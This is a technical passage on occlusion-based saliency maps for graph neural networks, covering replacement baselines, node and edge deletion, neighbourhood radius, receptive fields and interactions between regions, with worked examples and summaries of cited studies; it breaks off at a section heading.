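Prediction difference analysis avoids a single constant by trying many values and averaging the predictions. Zintgraf and colleagues used it on images, and *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification* adapts it to node features. For feature i, the average prediction without the feature is

P̄ = average of P(correct class | other features, x̂) over sampled values x̂

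and the score is

PDA(i) = max(0, P(correct class | all features) − P̄)

Ideally, the samples would come from the distribution of feature i given all the other features, so that every combination is plausible. Modelling that distribution can take too much computation, so the method draws x̂ from the training data instead. It weights each value in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples in that value's class, so that large classes don't dominate the average.

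The paper tests this on a synthetic graph of 60 nodes with two features each. The first is noise, and the second is the same noise plus an amount that depends on the node's class. In all ten repetitions on an example node, prediction difference analysis, a learned mask and a gradient method each identified the second feature as the important one. The researchers then converted each method's scores into shares that add up to one and measured the squared error against the ideal answer of 0 and 1. The error was 0.30 for prediction difference analysis, 0.29 for the mask and 0.17 for the gradient method. This comparison is not entirely fair, because scores confined to the range 0 to 1 cannot produce shares of exactly 0 and 1.

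The standard deviation between repetitions was 0.0004 for prediction difference analysis and 0.03 for the mask, which draws its random replacement values only once before each optimisation. Averaging over many draws gives a more stable score, but each draw requires one pass through the network.

Averaging does not remove the blind spot, though. In a weighted sum, the average prediction over sampled values equals the prediction at their mean, so sampling gives the same score as using that mean as c. The blind spot remains because the predictions are averaged before the change is measured. Suppose the original probability is 0.6 and two sampled values give 0.9 and 0.3. These average to 0.6, so the score is zero. Averaging the absolute changes instead gives a score of 0.3. This suits a sensitivity map better and also avoids having to average angles.

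The test above scored feature columns, not neighbourhoods. Drawing a separate value for each node in a neighbourhood would produce a patch of noise, which is as unrealistic as a constant. If participants share a mesh, one can instead copy the whole patch from the same location in another participant. The patch then keeps a real spatial pattern, and only its border is artificial. Copying from 20 participants per patch would increase the number of passes for the main cortical map from 10,980 to about 220,000.

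### Cutting nodes out of the graph

Occlusion leaves the edges in place, so it also preserves each node's degree (its number of neighbours). *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses a fixed baseline and describes the preserved topology as a property of the method. It also notes that removing edges or nodes could reveal other properties of the network.

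To remove a node's effect entirely, *GraphSVX* isolates the node instead of giving it random or expected features. Graph networks cannot handle missing features, so the method still needs a replacement value for the explained node's own features, and it uses the dataset mean.

Isolation can remove a distant node's indirect influence. If a node three hops away is the only one left in the graph besides the explained node, its information can't reach the output. *GraphSVX* therefore restores one shortest path between the two and gives the nodes along it mean features. Messages then pass through nodes that hold a constant, as they do in ordinary occlusion. The method restores only one route, even if the distant node normally reaches the output by several.

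Deleting a node can also change the output because it leaves adjacent nodes with fewer neighbours. Suppose a node has three neighbours with the features 3, 6 and 9, and we remove the last one. If the layer adds the features, the result falls from 18 to 9. If it averages them, it now divides by two instead of three, and the result falls from 6 to 4.5.

| Treatment of the neighbour with 9 | Sum | Change in sum | Average | Change in average |
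|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 18 | – | 6 | – |
| Replaced by 0 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Replaced by the mean, 6 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Deleted | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

When the layer sums its neighbours' values, deleting a neighbour is the same as replacing its value with zero. When the layer averages them, deletion also raises the weight of each remaining neighbour. Suppose a node has three neighbours, one with the value 9 and two whose values average 4.5. Deleting the 9 raises the weight of the other two from a third to a half each, which gives the same result as replacing the 9 with 4.5. Deletion in an averaging layer is therefore equivalent to replacing a neighbour's value with the average of the remaining ones, which varies from node to node.

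Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, work this out for edges. They compare structural deletion, which removes an edge and recalculates all the weights, with message suppression, which sets the edge's message to zero and keeps the weights. When a layer adds up weighted messages, the results of the two interventions in the first layer differ at a node by

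gap = sum of (new weight − old weight) × message, over the surviving edges

In the table, the gap between 4.5 and 3 is (1/2 − 1/3) × (3 + 6) = 1.5, and none of it comes from the removed edge.

Di Mauro and colleagues then tested how much this matters on nine graph-classification datasets and three types of network. For each trained network, they used integrated gradients to rank the edges twice, once based on deletion and once based on suppression. They removed the top-ranked edges from each ranking, both by deletion and by suppression, and measured the change in the output. For GIN, which adds messages without weighting them, the two interventions agreed to within 0.00001 on all nine datasets, as the theory predicts. The other two types, GCN and GATv2, weight messages by degree and by learned attention, respectively. For these, the comparison between the rankings depended on the removal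 method in 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and network type. In nine of the 11, each ranking produced the larger change under the intervention used to generate it. They do not say that either intervention is correct, but recommend stating which one was used and testing both if the scientific question does not settle the choice.

This is strong evidence that "removal" is ambiguous on graphs, but occluding node features differs from both interventions. An occluded node still relays its neighbours' values, whereas suppression blocks the message in every layer. Attention networks calculate message weights from the node values, so replacing features changes the weights of the remaining messages even though every edge stays in place.

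Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, give a further reason for caution. A network trained on graphs in which every node has many neighbours may become unstable when some nodes have few. An edge may also be useless except for its part in the normalisation, in which case deleting it changes the output although its message carries nothing of interest. Their method, GraphMask, therefore replaces each unnecessary message m with a learned constant b:

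new message = z × m + (1 − z) × b

The variable z is 1 for messages to keep and 0 for messages to replace. Training fits one replacement value b per layer and a small classifier that chooses z, to replace as many messages as possible while keeping the prediction nearly the same.

GraphMask was tested on a network that decides whether a star-shaped graph has more edges of one colour than of another, so every edge of either colour is relevant. A search for the largest set of edges that could be deleted without changing the answer found only 16.7% of the relevant edges, because a single edge of the winning colour is enough to preserve the answer. GraphMask found all of them with 98.8% precision. The improvement does not come from the learned constants b, since a version that also used learned constants but chose which messages to replace (z) separately for each graph found only 26.2%. Because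 training selects b to make replacement harmless, GraphMask shows which messages can be replaced without changing the network's answer, but does not measure the size of each node's effect.

Deletion has a more basic drawback for a network that makes a prediction at every node, because a deleted node has no prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues' neighbourhoods overlap the scored region, so deleting them would remove some of the angles that the score compares. It would also leave a hole in the mesh. On a regular mesh, each vertex along the hole's edge would lose one or two of its six neighbours. Deletion makes more sense for molecules and other graphs with a single output, where graphs of different sizes already occur in training.

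### Flat patches and other unfamiliar inputs

Replacing a neighbourhood with a constant c creates a patch where every node has the same features. Real cortex never looks like this, because curvature changes continuously across folds. At the border of the patch, the features jump from c to their real values, which can resemble the edge of a fold. Both artefacts grow with the radius k. On a regular triangular mesh, increasing k from 1 to 10 raises the number of identical nodes from 7 to 331 and the number of edges crossing the border from 18 to 126.

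The network's response to such a patch may have little to do with the information that the patch replaced. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite the case of a handwritten-digit classifier that assigned a class to pure noise with 91% confidence. They tried to correct occlusion maps of images for this problem. A separate network calculates an inlier score s, which estimates how typical the occluded image is of the training data. It is based on the highest similarity between the image's internal features and any of the known classes. The original image has s = 1, an entirely grey image has s = 0, and occluded images fall between them. The corrected score is

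score = P(class | original) − s × P(class | occluded)

The formula reduces the influence of predictions on atypical images, but it raises the saliency of patches whose occlusion makes an image atypical. Suppose the probability is 0.8 both before and after occlusion. The ordinary score is zero, but with s = 0.5 the corrected score is 0.4. A patch that the classifier ignores can look important because covering it makes the image unusual.

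The results are mixed. One measure was deletion, in which the researchers remove the highest-scoring pixels first and a lower number is better.

| Images and classifier | Deletion, ordinary | Deletion, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.179 | 0.152 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| VOC, ResNet50 | 0.183 | 0.251 |
| VOC, VGG16 | 0.098 | 0.159 |

The correction made three of the four results worse. It improved all four on a modified deletion measure, but that measure is biased towards the method because it multiplies by the same inlier score. With the correction, the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the labelled object slightly more often on ImageNet and less often on VOC. The 39 participants in a user study preferred the corrected maps, but Qiu and colleagues chose the images from those where the two methods visibly differed.

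Qiu and colleagues suggest that their approach would also suit graph networks. It would not work unchanged for a predicted angle, because multiplying 90° by 0.5 gives a different direction rather than a less confident prediction. Multiplying the whole change by s would avoid this problem but lower the scores of large patches simply because they are large.

Zero causes a more specific distortion, which Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, call scale drift. They study methods that multiply messages by a mask between 0 and 1. If the edges with a mask of zero carry 30% of the total squared size of a layer's messages, the total falls by at least 30%, and the effect accumulates from layer to layer. The output may then change because the messages have become smaller overall, whatever information they held. Their alternative mixes each message m with a random vector ε of the same length:

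new message = √ρ × m + √(1 − ρ) × ε

The message is intact at ρ = 1 and random at ρ = 0, and its expected squared length is the same for every ρ. On two tasks involving molecular rings, this noise disturbed the networks' internal values 70.9% less than masking did and damaged the prediction 78.8% less.

A smaller disturbance is an advantage when the method keeps the edges known to matter. But Luo and colleagues also kept randomly chosen edges and replaced the messages on the rest. On the ring-counting task, the damage to the prediction was 0.59 with masking and only 0.04 with noise. Noise should have replaced most of the relevant messages in that test, so the small change suggests that this noise may be too weak to reveal what the network uses. The test also replaced messages in every layer, whereas occlusion changes the node features once, at the input.

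Another approach is to train the network on occluded inputs so that flat patches are not new to it. Di Mauro and colleagues mention GInX-Eval, an evaluation method that retrains the model on altered graphs. However, retraining produces a different network, whose saliency map may not describe the original.

### Repeating the map with a second value

In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) measured how much the constant can matter. They occluded many sets of atoms in small molecules and recorded how much the output varied across the sets. The standard deviation was 0.20 when c was the mean of the molecule's node features, 0.24 when it was zero, and 6.45 when it was one for every feature. The features are categorical, so a node of all ones represents an impossible atom that belongs to every category at once, and using it as the replacement made the output vary about 30 times as much.

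Heidari and Rabusseau call the importance scores of single nodes robust to the baseline because their fast approximation had a cosine similarity of at least 0.976 to the exact scores with each of three baselines. Each comparison uses a single baseline, so the results show that the approximation works with all three, but not that the three rank the atoms in the same order. The same applies to their test of deleting nodes instead of replacing features, where the similarity was 0.989.

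A researcher can check the agreement by recomputing the whole map with a different c. For the cortical surface, this takes another 10,980 passes, which is few compared with the passes already run on five networks. The second value should be realistic but clearly different from the first, such as the training mean plus one standard deviation, or a patch from another participant. No node can equal two different constants, so a node that scores near zero in one map and high in the other may have scored low because its original value was close to the replacement value used in that map.

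Every saliency map should be computed with at least two replacement values, and all the resulting maps should be published. They should be compared by rank, because a more extreme constant can raise all the scores together. A single correlation is not enough, since neighbouring nodes on a mesh have similar scores anyway and a high correlation can hide a local disagreement. Nodes that are among the highest-scoring tenth in only one map should therefore be marked.

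## Choosing the neighbourhood size

A radius of k hops can cover a handful of nodes on one graph and thousands on another. The network's depth also limits how far message passing can carry the effect of an occlusion. A saliency map therefore changes with k partly for reasons unrelated to what the nodes contain.

### How many nodes a radius covers

On a path, where the nodes form a single row, each extra hop adds one node at each end, so a k-hop neighbourhood contains 2k + 1 nodes. In a regular triangular mesh, 6r nodes lie exactly r hops from the centre, and adding these rings to the centre node gives 1 + 3k(k + 1). In a tree where every node has three neighbours, each newly reached node leads to two more, so the total is 3 × 2^k − 2.

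| Graph and position of the centre | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path, interior | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Triangular mesh, interior | 7 | 19 | 37 | 61 | 331 |
| Triangular mesh, on a straight border | 5 | 12 | 22 | 35 | 176 |
| Tree of degree three | 4 | 10 | 22 | 46 | 3,070 |

The tree has fewer nodes than the mesh at first but overtakes it at k = 5, with 94 nodes against 91. The number of nodes within reach can grow exponentially with the number of hops, as *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025) notes. Most real graphs contain loops, which slow this growth because different routes lead to the same nodes.

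Real datasets differ in the same way. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge et al., 2025) compares two benchmarks. In one, the graphs are peptides (short chains of amino acids), and they resemble paths because each atom has 2.04 neighbours on average. In the other, the nodes are superpixels (small patches of a photograph) with 5.65 neighbours on average, close to the six of a triangular mesh. A radius of 3 would cover roughly seven atoms in a peptide but several times as many superpixels.

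The count also varies within a graph. On the mesh, a two-hop neighbourhood is a hexagon with rows of 3, 4, 5, 4 and 3 nodes. If the centre lies on a straight border, the two rows on one side are missing, which leaves 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 nodes instead of 19. A k-hop neighbourhood centred on such a border has (k + 1)(3k + 2)/2 nodes, which is 71% of the interior count at k = 1 and 53% at k = 10.

A larger radius also spreads the border effect inwards. At k = 1, only centres on the border have incomplete neighbourhoods. The main cortical-surface map uses k = 10, so the neighbourhood of a centre five rows from a straight border loses five of the hexagon's 21 rows and covers 266 nodes instead of 331. Even if all nodes mattered equally, the map would fade gradually over the last ten rows, and a reader could easily mistake this for a real gradient in importance.

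### Limits set by the network's depth

If a network with L message-passing layers makes a prediction at every node, the prediction at the centre v depends only on nodes within L hops of v. An occlusion with k = L already covers all of these nodes, so the change in the prediction at v is the same for every k ≥ L.

Bianchi (2026), in *Reachability is not enough*, proves the limit on reach and shows how sharp it can be. In one experiment, networks had to copy a label from a marked source node to a marked query node on a path. One of them, Stable-ChebNet, could combine information over at most 20 hops. It copied the label correctly in 95% of cases at a distance of 20 and in 20% at a distance of 21, which is chance level for five labels.

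Occlusion can also change the prediction at any other node within L hops of an occluded node, so the affected predictions can lie up to k + L hops from the centre. Each increase in k can affect more predictions as well as occlude more nodes. An average over a scored region can therefore keep changing after the centre's prediction has stopped changing. If the farthest node of the region is ρ hops from the centre, the average can change until k = ρ + L, when the occlusion covers the receptive field of every scored node.

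The four-node row A–B–C–D shows both effects. With two layers and a replacement value of zero, occlusions centred on A give these changes:

| k | Occluded nodes | Change at A | Average change over A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | A, B | 6.5 | 5 |
| 2 | A, B, C | 8 | 10.625 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | 8 | 15.625 |

The change at A stops growing at k = 2, the number of layers, while the average grows by almost half between k = 2 and k = 3. In the cortical-surface network, which has 12 layers, average scores could keep rising well beyond k = 12.

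Scoring each centre by the change in its own prediction has a further problem at k = L. On a perfectly regular mesh, every interior node then has the same occluded surroundings, so the network predicts the same value q at each of them. The score at v is the original prediction minus q, so the saliency map is the original prediction map minus a constant. It contains no information about which anatomy or atoms produced the predictions. For this kind of score, k should stay below L.

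Global pooling removes the limit because the readout covers all nodes, so the score can keep changing as the neighbourhood grows until it covers the whole graph. Bianchi lists other designs that extend a network's reach, including global attention, which lets every node exchange information directly with every other node. A virtual node, which is an extra node connected to all the others, has a similar effect because it puts any two nodes within two hops of each other.

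When the model has a single output for the whole graph, the map becomes uniform once k is large enough for every neighbourhood to cover the graph, because every occlusion then produces the same input and the same score. Just below that k, central nodes tend to score higher because their neighbourhoods cover more of the graph. If the readout of the four-node row is a sum, the two-hop neighbourhoods of B and C cover all four nodes and score 62.5, while those of A and D score 42.5 and 57.5. At k = 3, all four score 62.5. Small molecules reach this point at a small k. For example, a radius of 3 covers a six-atom ring from any starting atom.

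### How far influence reaches in practice

The number of layers gives the greatest possible reach, but most of the influence on a prediction usually comes from much closer. The nodes that contribute noticeably make up the effective receptive field. Finder, Shapira Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Effective Receptive Field of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, work this out for an infinite path on which every layer replaces a node's value with the sum of its two neighbours' values. After three layers, the central value is

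1 × (node at −3) + 3 × (node at −1) + 3 × (node at 1) + 1 × (node at 3)

These weights are a row of Pascal's triangle, because each one counts the three-step walks between the two nodes. Many walks double back and end near their starting point, but only one reaches the farthest node on each side. After 12 layers, 96% of the total weight lies within six hops, and each of the two nodes at distance 12 has a weight of 1 in 4,096. After L layers, at most exp(−d²/2L) of the weight lies d or more hops away on one side, so the effective receptive field widens roughly with the square root of the depth.

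Bianchi reaches the same square-root rule for networks that repeatedly average over neighbours, so doubling the range takes about four times as many steps. Bianchi also measured trained networks on a task that required information from the whole graph. In a five-layer GatedGCN, a common message-passing network, 90% of the influence came from within 4.2 hops on average. In a 20-layer version, this distance was 10.1 hops, about half the maximum. Adding global attention to another network, GraphGPS, raised the distance from 3.7 to 48 hops.

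Bamberger and colleagues summarise influence by its average distance. They take the size of the gradient of the output at u with respect to each node v as a weight and compute

range(u) = sum of (weight of v × distance from u to v) / sum of weights

For A in the four-node row, the weights are 1.25, 1 and 0.25, so the range is (0 × 1.25 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25)/2.5 = 0.6 hops, although the receptive field extends two hops. Ten-layer message-passing networks had a range of only 2 to 3 hops on the superpixel graphs, where two nodes are 10.7 hops apart on average. A six-layer network had a range of about 1 hop on the peptides. Networks with global attention had a range of about 10 hops on the superpixels and more on the peptides. They predicted better than the message-passing networks on the superpixels but worse on the peptides, so a long range is not always useful.

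Studies disagree about how steeply influence falls. The path calculation gives exponential decay, but *Effects of Dropout on Performance in Long-range Graph Learning Tasks* (2025) found a slower, polynomial decay in a six-layer linear network on 100 molecular graphs. Six hops is a short range for telling the two apart, and real molecules branch and contain rings. The paper also proves that randomly dropping edges during training, a common way to prevent overfitting, reduces the influence of nodes L hops away in a linear network. Two networks with the same number of layers can therefore have different effective ranges.

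A node can have no effect on a trained network's predictions even when it is well inside the receptive field. In Bianchi's copying task, a 20-layer GatedGCN trained on distances of 2 to 10 hops copied the source node's label almost perfectly at those distances. At 15 hops, changing that label did not change any of its predictions.

All these measures describe the influence of individual nodes, whereas an occlusion combines whole rings, and outer rings contain more nodes. Suppose each node's influence halves with every hop. On the mesh, the centre is the most influential single node, with an influence of 1, but the next four rings have totals of 3, 3, 2.25 and 1.5. In the tree of degree three, the number of nodes doubles from ring to ring, which offsets the halving, so every ring contributes 1.5. The score would keep growing with k until k reached the limit set by the network's depth or the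 end of the graph.

When the effective range is short, the last few hops before k = L therefore often add little to the centre's own change, while they blur the map and enlarge the occluded area. However, k = 1 may still be too small.

### Four ways a score can change with k

The simplest model of a neighbourhood score treats the nodes as independent:

Δ = sum of w × (x − c) over the occluded nodes

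Here w is a node's weight and x its feature. Real networks are not additive, but the model shows how the arrangement of contributions affects the curve of Δ against k. The table gives four examples for an interior centre on a triangular mesh.

| Contributions | k = 1 (7 nodes) | k = 2 (19) | k = 3 (37) | k = 4 (61) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every node contributes 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
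| Every node contributes 0.01 or −0.01 at random (typical size of Δ) | 0.026 | 0.044 | 0.061 | 0.078 |
| One node two hops away contributes 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The seven inner nodes contribute 0.14, and the next ring −0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every node contributes equally, Δ is proportional to the number of occluded nodes, so a larger score at a larger radius shows only that more nodes were occluded. At a given radius, all interior centres score the same. Centres on a straight border score 0.05, 0.12, 0.22 and 0.35, so the map shows a pattern even though all nodes matter equally.

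Contributions of random sign mostly cancel. The typical size of their sum is 0.01 times the square root of the number of nodes, which on a mesh grows roughly in proportion to k. Adjacent centres share 4 of their 7 nodes at k = 1 and 52 of 61 at k = 4, so their scores have correlations of 0.57 and 0.85. At larger radii, the map therefore shows smooth patches of high and low scores that look like distinct regions, even though the contributions have no spatial pattern.

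A single influential node produces a step in the score, which is zero until the neighbourhood reaches the node and constant afterwards. On the map, every centre within k hops of the node has the same score, so one node appears as a plateau of 19 centres at k = 2 and 61 at k = 4. The width of the plateau depends on k, not on the size of anything in the data.

The last row of the table is the most misleading for anyone who uses a single radius. The centre appears to matter at k = 1 but appears irrelevant from k = 2 onwards. A network that compares a node with its surroundings, for instance to detect a peak in curvature, can produce this pattern because it gives the centre and the surrounding ring weights of opposite sign. Negative weights are not unusual. Chebyshev filters, a type of graph layer that Bianchi tests, combine positive and negative contributions, which helps them reach farther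 than plain averaging with the same number of steps. Taking absolute values after the occlusion does not help because the contributions have already cancelled.

A sigmoid output also changes the curve. If every node contributes 0.1 to the raw score, occlusion lowers that score by 0.7, 1.9, 3.7 and 6.1 at the four radii.

| Original raw score | Original probability | Fall at k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
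|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.095 | 0.356 | 0.726 | 0.865 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.130 |

In the first row, the fall in probability cannot exceed 0.881. Increasing k to 5 adds 30 nodes that each contribute as much as the others, but the fall only grows from 0.865 to 0.880. In the second row, the initial probability is so high that the smaller occlusions barely change it. A researcher looking only at probabilities would conclude that the first input depends on a small area and the second on a large one, even though the contributions are identical. If the network provides a raw score, the curve against k should use it.

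The same curve shape can have different causes. A plateau can mean that one node matters, that the output has saturated, that k has reached L, or that the outer nodes cancel. The raw score shows whether the output has saturated, and the number of layers shows whether depth could be the cause. Distinguishing the other two requires occluding each ring separately, although the rings' effects may not add up in a real network.

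### Cell nuclei and gene networks

Few graph studies report results for several radii. An early exception is *Visualization for Histopathology Images using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sureka, Patil and colleagues, 2020). Its graphs represented microscope images of tumours. Each node was a cell nucleus, and an edge joined any two nuclei less than 100 pixels apart. One network distinguished invasive breast cancer from in-situ cancer, which has not spread into the surrounding tissue, and another distinguished two grades of prostate cancer. The graphs averaged 1,546 nodes for the breast images and 613 for the prostate images.

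The researchers scored each nucleus by how much the predicted probability fell when they removed it. To make the fall easier to see, they also removed all its one-hop neighbours and their edges. This is closer to deleting nodes than to replacing their features, but it involves the same choice of radius. They also tried two and three hops and found similar results.

Occluding one, two or three hops removes very different amounts of tissue. A breast image measures 2,048 × 1,536 pixels, so if its nuclei were evenly spread, a circle with a radius of 100 pixels would contain about 15 of them. Two and three hops can reach at most 200 and 300 pixels, and circles with those radii would contain about 62 and 139 nuclei. If each nucleus contributed equally and the output were not saturated, the score should therefore be up to nine times as large for three hops as for one.

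If the results were similar in that the probability fell by about the same amount at each neighbourhood size, equal contributions from the nuclei would not explain this unless the output had already saturated at one hop. One or a few influential nuclei close to the centre could explain it, as could outer nuclei whose effects cancel out. The network's depth is an unlikely explanation, because learned pooling and fully connected layers connect every nucleus to the output.

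If the maps looked similar, equal contributions fit well. Sureka and colleagues coloured the nuclei by relative importance, so a ninefold increase everywhere would leave the maps unchanged. In the invasive cancers, their one-hop maps highlighted nearly all the nuclei, as equal contributions would. In the in-situ cancers, the maps highlighted the outer layer of the glands, as pathologists would expect. If only those nuclei mattered, the highlighted band should become clearly wider at three hops, since it would then include centres up to 300 pixels away. The average fall in raw score at each radius would show which explanation is right.

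In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) examined distance directly, though not with occlusion. Their graph links genes whose proteins are associated, and each gene's feature is its activity in a tissue sample. A network with three message-passing layers and global mean pooling distinguishes breast tumours from normal tissue. The researchers scored every gene with four explanation methods and averaged the scores by distance from the well-known cancer genes TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC.

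With integrated gradients, the average score per gene peaked at one hop for all four. Around BRCA1, the average was 0 at the gene itself, 0.047 at one hop, 0.022 at two, 0.0014 at three and 0.00013 at four. Higgins and colleagues call this an "eye-of-the-storm" profile and conclude that the signal lies more in a disease gene's neighbourhood than in the gene itself.

The results of the other methods only partly match those of occlusion. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the prediction backwards through the layers, gave a flatter profile, with higher scores at two hops than at one around BRCA1. Plain gradients sometimes gave the central gene a high score. GNNExplainer, which learns a mask that preserves the prediction, gave scores that rose with distance, from 0.005 at one hop to 0.066 at four. The peak at one hop therefore depends partly on the method.

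The zero scores at the centre could be an artefact of the input data. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation both depend on the size of a gene's input, while plain gradients do not. ESR1 and TP53 scored zero with integrated gradients but high with plain gradients. This would happen if their input values equalled the baseline in every sample, for example because of missing data. Occlusion similarly misses a node whose features already equal c. Checking the inputs of the four genes would show whether the "eye" is biological.

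Even if the profile is correct, k = 1 may not be the best radius for occlusion, because the scores are averages per gene and the rings differ greatly in size. BRCA1 and its direct neighbours make up 775 of roughly 19,000 genes. Multiplying the number of genes by their average score gives a total of about 36 for this neighbourhood and about 196 for all other genes. Very little of the 196 can come from beyond two hops, where the averages are tiny, so the two-hop ring has more than four times the total attribution of the one-hop ring. For MYC, the one-hop neighbourhood contains 2,024 genes and has a larger total than all other genes combined. These totals ignore sign, and contributions of opposite sign would cancel in an occlusion.

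The gene network also shows that, on a graph with hubs, the same number of hops can cover very different numbers of nodes. One hop from TP53 covers 2,056 genes, about a tenth of the graph, while many other genes have only a few neighbours. A map with k = 1 would compare the loss of a tenth of the input with the loss of almost nothing. Higgins and colleagues ranked genes by the average attribution within two hops divided by the average farther away. With integrated gradients, this ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the number of neighbours, even though averaging removes the direct effect of neighbourhood size.

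### Signal and spatial resolution

Occluding a larger neighbourhood combines more small effects but locates them less precisely. Image researchers face the same choice when they select a patch size. In *Siamese neural networks for continuous disease severity evaluation and change detection*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2020) used occlusion on photographs of the retina and X-rays of the knee, both reduced to 224 × 224 pixels. By trial and error, they chose patches of 8 × 8 pixels for the retina and 32 × 32 for the knee, which is 16 times the area, based on the "tradeoff between spatial sensitivity and noise". The difference makes sense because the retinal disease changes narrow blood vessels, while the knee disease changes a whole joint.

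The additive model shows why the best size depends on the structure of interest. Suppose 19 neighbouring mesh nodes, a patch with a radius of two hops, each contribute 0.01. On top of this, every node in the mesh contributes another 0.01 or −0.01 at random, as a background that has nothing to do with the patch. An occlusion centred on the patch then gives:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
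| Contribution of the patch | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Typical size of the background | 0.026 | 0.044 | 0.061 | 0.078 |
| Ratio | 2.6 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |

The patch stands out best when the occlusion has the same radius. A smaller occlusion misses part of the signal, and a larger one adds only background. The total score tends to be largest at k = 4, where the patch is hardest to distinguish, so a clearer drop is not a sufficient reason to increase the radius.

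Too large a radius can also put the highest score on the wrong node. Suppose two influential nodes lie four hops apart in the same row of the mesh, and each contributes 0.5. At k = 1, the map has two separate plateaus of seven centres, one around each node. At k = 2, the node halfway between them is the only centre whose neighbourhood contains both, so it scores 1 even though it contributes nothing itself. The two influential nodes score only 0.5 each.

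One way to avoid choosing a single size is to combine several. Vecchi, Mullan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sensitivity of CNN image analysis to multifaceted measurements of neurite growth*, for a network that classifies microscope images of nerve cells. They occluded overlapping squares with sides of 20, 25, 30 and 35 pixels and averaged the results at each point. The largest square has about three times the area of the smallest, but even the smallest is coarse compared with the fine branches of a nerve cell.

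On a mesh, averaging scores across radii in the same way would give the largest radius too much influence. If every node contributes equally, the average of the four scores from k = 1 to k = 4 is 0.31, and k = 4 accounts for almost half of it. In the example where the second ring cancels the inner nodes, the average is 0.035, which hides both the effect at k = 1 and its disappearance at k = 2, whereas a separate map for each k would show them.

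If researchers know the size of the structure they are looking for, such as a ring of atoms or one bank of a fold, they should start with a radius that matches it. If they don't, they can test several radii on a sample of centres before computing a full map. On the cortical surface, 50 centres, six radii and 10 participants would take 3,000 passes, less than a third of the passes needed for one full map. Researchers should include centres near the border in the sample and record the number of occluded nodes with each score.

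This trial should use different participants from the final map. Otherwise, researchers could easily keep the radius that highlights the region they expect, and the map's agreement with their expectation would no longer be evidence that the map is right.

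## Separating the inner region from the outer ring

A two-hop neighbourhood contains the one-hop neighbourhood. In the additive model, where each node contributes independently, the two-hop score is the one-hop score plus the contribution of the additional nodes. In most networks, however, either of two parts of a neighbourhood can be enough for the prediction, or the prediction can need both, so occluding them together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects.

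### Three occlusions of one centre

To measure the difference, divide the neighbourhood of a centre into two regions. The inner region A contains the nodes within a small radius, and the outer ring B contains the other nodes within the larger radius. (In earlier examples, these letters stood for single nodes.) Then occlude A alone, B alone, and the whole neighbourhood, A∪B. The interaction term is

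I = Δ(A∪B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

Suppose regions A and B each hold a single number, a and b, both equal to 1, and the replacement value c is 0. If the output is max(a, b), occluding one region leaves the output at 1 because the other region is still 1, so both separate scores are 0. Occluding both lowers the output to 0, so the joint score is 1 and I = +1. If the output is a·b, occluding either region or both lowers it to 0, so all three scores are 1 and I = −1.

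| Output | Δ(A) | Δ(B) | Δ(A∪B) | I | Increase from the small to the large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| a·b | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The last column is Δ(A∪B) − Δ(A), the step at the ring on a curve of score against radius. By the definition of I, this step equals Δ(B) + I, so subtracting scores at successive radii attributes both the ring's own effect and the entire interaction to the ring. The step is larger than the ring's own effect when I is positive and smaller when I is negative. With max(a, b), the curve rises from 0 to 1 at the ring, although occluding the ring alone changes nothing. With a·b, the curve is flat there, although occluding the ring alone reduces the output to 0.

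The step measures how much the ring matters once the inner region is gone. But the inner region is present when the network makes its normal predictions, so the relevant score there is Δ(B).

Ordinary graph networks can produce both signs, even if they only add values and apply ReLUs. With the same inputs, ReLU(a + b − 1) gives the same three scores as a·b, and 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) gives the same three scores as max(a, b). Attention layers also contain products, because their message weights depend on the node features.

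*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* shows how large such effects can be in molecules. In a molecule that a network correctly classified as mutagenic, the interactions within the nitrogen dioxide groups contributed more than the nitrogen atoms themselves. In another molecule, with a benzene ring, the largest positive interaction involved all six carbon atoms of the ring. This six-way term disappears if any of the six atoms is missing. A one-hop occlusion centred on a ring atom covers three of them and removes the whole term, so extending the occlusion to the far side of the ring removes nothing more of it. A reader of the radius curve could conclude that the far side is irrelevant, even though the prediction depends on it just as much.

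The same work proves a limit on which nodes can interact. If a network adds or averages its node values and passes the result through a linear output layer, two nodes can interact only if some node has both in its receptive field. In a network with two message-passing layers, nodes more than four hops apart therefore cannot interact. The limit still allows an inner region and the ring around it to interact, because they touch. It does not hold for a deeper readout. When the researchers replaced the linear output layer of a two-layer network with a small neural network, interactions appeared between atoms that shared no receptive field.

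### What can change the sign

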